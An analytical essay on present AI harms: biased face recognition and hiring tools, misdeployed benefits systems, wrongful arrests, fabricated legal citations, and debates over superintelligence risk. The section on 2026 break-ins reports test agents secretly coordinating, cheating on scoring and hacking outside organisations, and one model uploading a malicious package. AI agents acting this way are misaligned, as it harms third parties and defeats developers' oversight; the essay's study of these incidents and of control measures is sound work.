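The problem arose in searches for people who were not on file. At a lower setting, these searches returned a false match for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

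The Home Office says that trained staff check every result, and that it has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known about the bias for more than a year. Police forces had argued against an earlier correction because the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A stricter cut-off does mean the police miss some real leads, but a looser one mostly harms people who do not benefit from it. False matches have already contributed to at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States.

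A buyer need not trade accuracy for fairness when choosing a program. In 2019 NIST found that the programs with the smallest differences between groups in database searches were also among the most accurate. Grother adds that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem when they have suitable data and a reason to try. Most programs that companies submit to NIST still show differences between groups.

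### Whether people do any better

Human decision-makers are biased too, as the experiments with job applications show. A fair assessment therefore compares a system with whoever would otherwise make the decision, and sometimes the software is less biased.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied more than 750,000 arrests in New York City, where judges decide whom to jail before trial. In a 2018 paper, they trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, then simulated its decisions. The algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people than judges did without increasing missed court dates, and could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The simulation does not show what judges would have done with the algorithm's advice. The researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, though they based this on differences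 in leniency between judges.

COMPAS fared less well in a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, also in 2018, which gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants without mentioning race. The participants' pooled judgements were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. They also had a similar racial imbalance, with false positive rates of 37 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white ones. Chouldechova's equation applies to human judgement as much as to software, so replacing COMPAS with a person would not have removed the conflict. Later experiments by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues produced results more favourable to algorithms. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each case whether they were right. Judges rarely get this feedback, and people did worse without it.

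Grother considers face recognition software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the people are tired, untrained or looking at members of an unfamiliar group. Having a person check the software's results is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and people's tendency to defer to the machine weakens it further.

Another advantage of software is that researchers can examine its bias much more closely than a human recruiter's. Gao and colleagues could show a model the same candidate under two names 24,024 times. No human recruiter would agree to that, and one who noticed the experiment would behave differently. A developer who finds a bias in software can also try to remove it and then repeat the test, whereas the effect of a training course on recruiters can't be checked with the same certainty. These advantages depend on somebody having the access and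 the incentive to run the test.

So the objection refutes the argument that a biased system should never replace a person. But to justify using a particular system, a deployer would have to show that it does better than the staff it replaces, and few publish such a comparison.

### One system, many employers

The comparison also changes when the same software replaces many different people, because a single flaw can then shut a good candidate out of every employer that uses it. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers whose recruiters each wrongly reject one good candidate in five. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject this candidate is about one in 10 million. If all ten employers instead use the same software with the same settings, and it makes as many mistakes as each recruiter did, the chance is one in five.

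Real recruiters share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, but they do differ. In the study by Kline, Rose and Walters, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so a Black applicant had better prospects at the other companies. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the opposite situation, in which employers all use the same algorithm, "algorithmic monoculture". They showed in 2021 that it can leave employers as a group with worse hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

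A bias in a shared system can also be corrected more widely. If an auditor finds one in software that thousands of employers use, the developer can repair it for all of them at once, which is much faster than retraining all their recruiters.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading court case about AI and hiring is against Workday, which sells personnel software, including tools that compare applicants with a vacancy, and says it has more than 11,500 customer organisations. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, in California, provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR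 hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026.

The applicants now want to sue on behalf of everyone affected, in nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse and to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, the software is less of a monoculture than the number of customers suggests.

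Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of fairness because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so the results could look the same even if the software were biased. A useful test would compare how often similar applicants from different groups advanced with the features on and off. Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

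Workday argues that there is no evidence its software scored the great majority of the people who joined the age claim. The filings do not establish whether it did, and applicants cannot tell from a standard rejection. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

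## Systems deployed where they do not fit

A system can treat every group alike and still be wrong for the job. A welfare office that chose whom to investigate by tossing a coin would select every group at the same rate, but would find fraud no better than chance. Misdeployment usually involves at least one of three faults. The system may not do what its seller or owner claims. It may work, but produce information other than what the decision requires. Or the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes may be unable to.

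### Systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics tend to make the mistake of assuming that the systems work. Audits of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from each group, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. The paper collects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which technology sold as AI or as data-driven did harm because it failed. Some of the tasks were impossible, such as telling from a face whether somebody is a criminal. In other cases the developers had built the system badly, it broke down in real conditions, or the seller had exaggerated what it could do. The paper concludes that buyers and regulators should first establish whether a system works, because one that doesn't has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

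Raji and colleagues largely concede the objection that "works" has no clear meaning. Fitness for the intended use is a poor test if that use is impossible, and a product can meet its maker's specifications because the maker set them too low. Still, some failures are plain under any definition. A more serious limit is that the cases were selected because something had failed, so they cannot show how often deployed systems fail. The paper also treats much of the worry about language models producing convincing fakes as hype, a view that was more plausible in 2022 than it is now.

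Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with a formula that calculated the hours from a questionnaire. Many people lost much of their care even though their health had not changed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

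People complained, but neither the state nor the software's supplier found anything wrong until a lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas forced them to examine the code. The software mishandled major conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann reports that it had miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. In 2018 a judge stopped the state from using the formula because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

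### Predicting what individuals will do

A system can also do what its developer intended and still be a bad basis for a decision. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college uses such a system if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, but not if it admits everybody above a certain test score.

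Developers defend predictive decision systems as accurate, fair and efficient. "Against Predictive Optimization" identifies seven flaws that undermine these claims and looks for them in eight influential systems, including COMPAS and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of need. It finds at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. Because the flaws are hard to remove by redesign, the paper concludes that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to show that it avoids them. At present, the people harmed by a system usually have to prove that it is flawed.

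The most basic flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court might set high bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend, but the bail can itself make reoffending more likely. The people a system is used on may also differ from those in its training data. Wang and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use to decide whom to release before trial. It is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people.

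Some outcomes are also hard to predict with any method. In 2017 the American company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An independent study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. People need a way to challenge even a good score, but a proper appeal requires staff and an explanation, which use up the savings that made the system attractive.

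Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have defended prediction by arguing that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. You only need to know whether it will rain, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy decision like this.

That reply does not defeat the case for prediction, because a judge's hunch about a defendant has several of the same flaws, and a fixed rule can be crude and untested. So the argument is stronger as a case about who should bear the burden of proof than as a case that every such system is illegitimate. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) develops the argument into a proposal that researchers study what happens when an office introduces a system, as well as how accurate the system's predictions are.

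### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began scoring applications for childcare benefit with a model trained on past applications, some correct and some not. The score therefore estimated the chance that an application was incorrect, which is different from fraud, since many people make mistakes on forms. Foreign nationality raised the score. Officials then reviewed the high-scoring applications, but according to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, nobody told them why a particular family had received a high score.

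The authority followed an all-or-nothing rule, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and more than a thousand children of affected parents went into care.

The scandal took years to come out. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to a group of parents in Eindhoven, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then pursued the story, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month.

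Wang and colleagues put too much blame on the algorithm when they write that it wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Investigators had put many families under suspicion by targeting whole childcare agencies, and the rule on repayments came from how officials and courts read the law. A perfectly accurate score would not have helped those parents. Where officials did use the scoring system, they misdeployed it by attaching it to a process that treated mistakes as fraud and gave parents little chance to respond.

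### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a system meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. The city trained the model on past investigations and chose a type of model that people can inspect. The model considered 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can indirectly reveal a person's background. The city hired outside consultants to check the work and sought the views of a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project. It later opened its records to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, which published the story in 2025.

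The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it did not know their nationality. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in training, and in tests the gap largely disappeared. In 2023 they tried the system for three months on roughly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it that November, after spending about €500,000.

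Some of the reversal may have been chance, because the pilot was small. With more data the developers might have corrected the bias again, but they had little reason to, since the system did no better than the staff it was meant to help. This supports Raji and colleagues' view that the first question should be whether a system works. The pilot exposed these problems with far less harm than the Arkansas and Dutch schemes did to the people they misjudged. However, it could not resolve the recipients' council's objection to treating applicants as suspects at all.

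### Arrests based on a likeness

A face recognition search finds the people in a database who look most like the person in a picture, but detectives want to know who committed the crime. If the culprit is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone else. A similarity score of 93 per cent does not mean there is a 93 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person, though an officer could easily read it that way.

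In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A face recognition search using grainy security footage produced a possible match: Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. A witness then picked his photograph from a line-up. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Dillon's behalf, describes what followed. The officer who applied for the warrant did not tell the court that the suspect was a regular customer, or that a search of licence-plate records had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to raise bail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

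The line-up did not independently confirm the match, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. Police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the suspect, so the people in them look less like the culprit than he does. A witness will therefore tend to pick the person the software chose, repeating its mistake. According to the ACLU, witnesses did this in more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches.

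The total of 15 known cases dates from July 2026. It does not appear to include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case would bring it to at least 16. Police in Kentucky arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed him to sue the detective, who denies wrongdoing. The judge held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

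Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, describe how Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the number known, because many defendants never learn that police used the software. In Miami, where police ran about 2,500 searches, fewer than 7 per cent of defendants were told, according to a *Washington Post* investigation recorded in the AI Incident Database. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many arrests follow from correct matches.

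Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, which fits the higher false-match rates that NIST has measured for Black people. Dillon is white, however, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* blames police bias and poor procedure. Biased software and poor police work can both contribute. A less biased program would produce fewer false matches, but officers could have cleared several of these people by checking where they lived, whatever the software returned. The police departments in the Dillon and Osorio cases already had policies that a match was only a lead.

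### Why people fail to catch the mistakes

The same thing went wrong on a much larger scale in Britain. In 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating in the English test that ETS ran for foreign students' visas. ETS's voice-matching software, meant to catch stand-ins, flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they agreed on 58 per cent of the 58,459 tests, or about 33,900. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it had nobody qualified to assess this evidence.

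Some of the accused had certainly cheated, but the number who had not is still disputed. Raji and colleagues report expert estimates of the error rate from 1 to 30 per cent, which would mean between about 340 and more than 10,000 mistakes among the invalid results. Students challenged the decisions in court, and a 2019 investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the government had done little to protect the innocent. By then more than 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country. Of 12,500 who appealed, 3,600 won.

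The two reviewers were a weak safeguard because both knew the software had flagged the recording. Automation bias probably made them too ready to trust its judgment. Hoffmann also suspects anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already been given. Neither bias is easy to spot in a single decision, and ETS evidently did not review the decisions as a whole.

Several recent experiments have measured how far people follow bad advice from AI. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Participants with no AI advice, or with neutral advice, chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers invented the recommendations and no one's job was at stake,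 so real recruiters might take more care, though they might also have less time.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI received advice from a chatbot on six written cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent for their diagnoses, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice was sound.

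The two medical studies were small, and they do not show that people should ignore AI. A doctor who rejects good advice also makes mistakes. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI trusted it too little and made less accurate decisions as a result.

Sometimes the reviewers have doubts but cannot act on them. When Idaho used a flawed formula to set disability benefits, the officials hearing appeals felt that questioning a result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to an account quoted by Raji and colleagues. American doctors can override NarxCare, a score for the risk that a patient will misuse opioids, but in some states law enforcement can search the same data without a warrant. Many doctors therefore follow the score to protect their licences, and some patients in severe pain go without medicine. In such cases a deployer can truthfully say that a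 person makes the final decision, even though that person has little freedom to depart from the system's result.

A human check is most useful when the reviewer has evidence that the system did not use, and the time and authority to act on it. Dillon's address was evidence of that kind, unlike a second look at the same blurred picture.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who use chatbots can usually look up a case to see whether it exists, but many don't. A legal citation has a very regular form, so a language model can easily write a convincing reference to a judgment that no court ever gave.

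The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief containing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers sent text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fake decisions instead of admitting the mistake.

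The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court cases involving material invented by AI. It includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill, a legal software company, it had 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older cases that Charlotin had only just found. The list also leaves out fakes that no one noticed.

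Most of the American filings came from people without a lawyer, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford quoted by Willison (2025). These people have the most to gain from free legal help but are the least able to check it. Answers from paid, specialised tools also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that consult real databases produced false material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers, though newer versions may do better.

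Opponents pay for the hours their lawyers spend searching for cases that do not exist, and the client of the lawyer who cited them may be harmed too. Some lawyers still win after such a blunder because they were right about the law, Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But a federal judge in New York ended one case over false citations, then in October 2026 ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports.

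## Whether the case depends on superintelligence

The systems behind the Dutch benefits scandal, the wrongful arrests and the invented court cases were all far from superintelligent. Cases like these are the starting point of a common argument for taking AI's present risks seriously. Different writers have supplied different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. *Systems that are not superintelligent already cause serious harm.* Hoffmann documents this from incident reports, and hardly anyone disputes it.
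2. *The causes are human purposes, institutional choices and data.* In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of AI's large social risks come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying problems society already has.
3. *So there is reason to act whatever one believes about superintelligence.* The same essay recommends "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops.
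4. *These risks deserve priority, or talk of superintelligence distracts from them.* A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Someone can accept that there is reason to act and still reject the claim about priority, which needs further premises.

### How far harm depends on capability

Hoffmann found that a system's risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with its capability. Many incidents involved simple software built for a single job. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which detects the sound of gunfire. A later evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest.

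In other cases the data was at fault. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, one input to Epic's sepsis tool was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool therefore looked good on past records, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

Hoffmann concludes that the context of a system and the way people design, test and govern it matter more than its power. This is a criticism of policies that judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. However, the conclusion rests on a collection of examples, not a calculated correlation, and counting incidents does not account for their severity. A benefits formula applied to every claimant will produce more complaints than a powerful model that few people could use for an attack, even if the attack would be far worse.

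Making a system more capable can also make it more dangerous before making it safer. American regulators investigating crashes of partly automated cars found many in which the autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Drivers stop watching the road because the car usually drives well, so they are not ready to take over when it fails.

Hacking is the clearest exception to Hoffmann's finding, since an agent that cannot find flaws in software cannot exploit them. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan expected advances in finding these flaws to favour defenders. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they accept that better agents could plausibly shift the advantage to attackers. They are not certain, but think agents might make widespread cyberattacks possible soon enough to justify urgent action.

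The harm from a badly designed benefits formula therefore depends little on how capable the system is, but the danger from hacking, and perhaps from biological weapons, depends on it a good deal. That danger still grows well before any system reaches Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. No user wanted this, so it is the hardest case to explain for the claim that these risks come from human purposes, institutional choices and data.

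In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack on Hugging Face largely to the test itself. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, each of which required the agent to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. The people who designed the exercises estimated that 30 to 40 per cent were impossible because the flaw was of no use to an attacker.

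Agents with impossible exercises started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score the exercises. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. They had already worked out the answers and could have passed just by submitting them, but they expected OpenAI to check their methods, which it was not doing.

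OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that those agents made mistakes.

Anthropic examined four incidents involving Claude models. In each, the company had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It withdrew that view in September after finding two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this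 could do harm.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as simulated. To test this, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the episode with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the target as a real company in its reasoning but assumed that the exercise included it. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue.

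Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training. It also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Many security professionals attributed these events to companies neglecting basic precautions. Many AI safety researchers instead saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developer intends, and expected worse incidents as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

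Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They blame OpenAI for inadequate protection and think the attack on Hugging Face would have been prevented by known methods of control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it is badly aligned. But they do not consider control a solved problem, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They think extra spending on control would achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

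Their reading fits the Hugging Face case well, since OpenAI chose the test, removed the filters and failed to isolate the agents. But those choices are only part of the explanation, because a model that kept to the stated limits would have harmed nobody, however badly the company had set up the test. Kaplan objects, correctly, that OpenAI had told the model to pursue advanced attacks, but the instructions also restricted how it could attack.

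The list of causes should therefore also include tendencies that a model acquires in training and that its developer did not want and cannot fully explain. Human choices were still among the causes in every case. The break-ins are also further evidence that systems well short of superintelligence can do harm.

### When measures conflict

The case for acting regardless of one's views on superintelligence is strongest for measures that would help however AI develops. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several, including more research on risks, early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers. A minister could support these whether they expected superintelligence next year or thought it impossible.

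Other measures would help under one forecast and do harm under another, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Their main example is wide access to powerful models, including open-weight ones. A software company with a good model can find and repair flaws in its own code before an attacker finds them. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software. If only a few licensed firms had such models, many defenders would lose this help, while a determined government could still train its own. But if a model turned out to be dangerously superintelligent, it would be much harder to control once it had been released to everybody.

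| Measure | If AI remains a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Open models and wide access | Strengthens defenders and competition | May make a superintelligence harder to control |
| Limiting powerful models to a few organisations | Concentrates the market, so one flaw can affect many products | May help to contain a superintelligence |

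Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work, because protecting against a superintelligence calls for central control, while protecting against ordinary abuses of power calls for the opposite. For now, they recommend that governments cautiously favour wide access and prepare to change course if AI develops differently.

Some critics of their outlook are open to their policies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes the idea that AI is merely a new tool, but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. It argues that if AI is not normal, slowing defences while adversaries improve their attacks is especially dangerous. It also says the United States and the West should keep control of the technology's direction, which is hard to reconcile with releasing models to everyone.

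Part of this conflict would remain even if superintelligence were impossible, because open-weight models are as available to criminals as to defenders. So the argument gives a government a reason to act, but it does not settle what the government should do about access to models, because that depends partly on a forecast.

### Whether present harms should come first

Misuse, data theft and bias are good reasons to work on those problems, but they don't show whether superintelligence would be safe or which risks to address first. Ranking the two kinds of risk requires comparing how bad each could be, how likely it is and how much difference extra effort would make. The first three steps of the argument cover only the risks that do not depend on superintelligence.

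Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may really be zero and research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. That risk was speculative because the asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements could settle the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, that risk is not speculative by this definition, because the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have yet to happen.

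Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk. The usual example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give such power to a system that had not proved itself on smaller jobs. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before it could gain that power.

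The break-ins of 2026 only partly support this reply. Testing revealed the faults, but the tests also harmed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan have since admitted that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, rejects the distinction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that nuclear war has no objective probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the risk of either nuclear war or AI catastrophe at 0 or 100 per cent. The group accepts that AI is the harder case, but considers this a difference of degree.

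It adds that the distinction would be a bad guide to policy even if it made sense. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China, but waiting for proof would have meant acting too late.

The COVID example is a good answer to anyone who ignores a danger until it is certain. But it is one example, chosen because the danger proved real, and the group also mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. The group admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly told governments to disregard speculative risks. In their essay, the two call for more research to reduce the uncertainty.

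A bigger difficulty for the priority claim is that it is conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that systemic harms such as inequality, job losses and entrenched discrimination become "far more important" than catastrophic ones *if* AI is a normal technology. The ranking therefore depends on a forecast about superintelligence, even though the reason to act on systemic harms does not. They also can't easily use probabilities to establish the ranking, because they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating AI risks, which would rule out calling the probability of catastrophe negligible.

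### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The charge of distraction is a claim about people's attention, so researchers can test it. Sinha made a version of this charge in September 2026, complaining that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion that month and that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern.

The main test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they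 differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated outcomes on measures that included how likely each was and how much it would matter.

Headlines about threats to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third experiment, which had more participants, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

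*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the study's findings by treating them as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

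Institutions may behave differently from survey participants. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope with the intention that other bodies would cover the rest, so the change does not show that warnings about superintelligence distract institutions from present harms. That would require evidence that a ministry, newspaper or funder had dropped work on those harms because of such warnings.

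Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at alarming the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such campaigns have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

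### Sceptical forecasts after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions in 2025. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that luck plays a large part in both, and that people are already close to the limit of possible performance. The AI Futures Project replied that there was no reason to put that limit at the human level.

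Both predictions now look doubtful. Professional forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems in 2025, but the gap has since narrowed, which counts against the prediction about forecasting without refuting it. On persuasion, AI was better than professional canvassers at raising money for charity in an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. But giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the experiment only begins to test the claim about self-interest.

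Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that the break-ins support another of their claims, that dangerous abilities will emerge gradually enough for people to respond. In their view, the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at covering their tracks.

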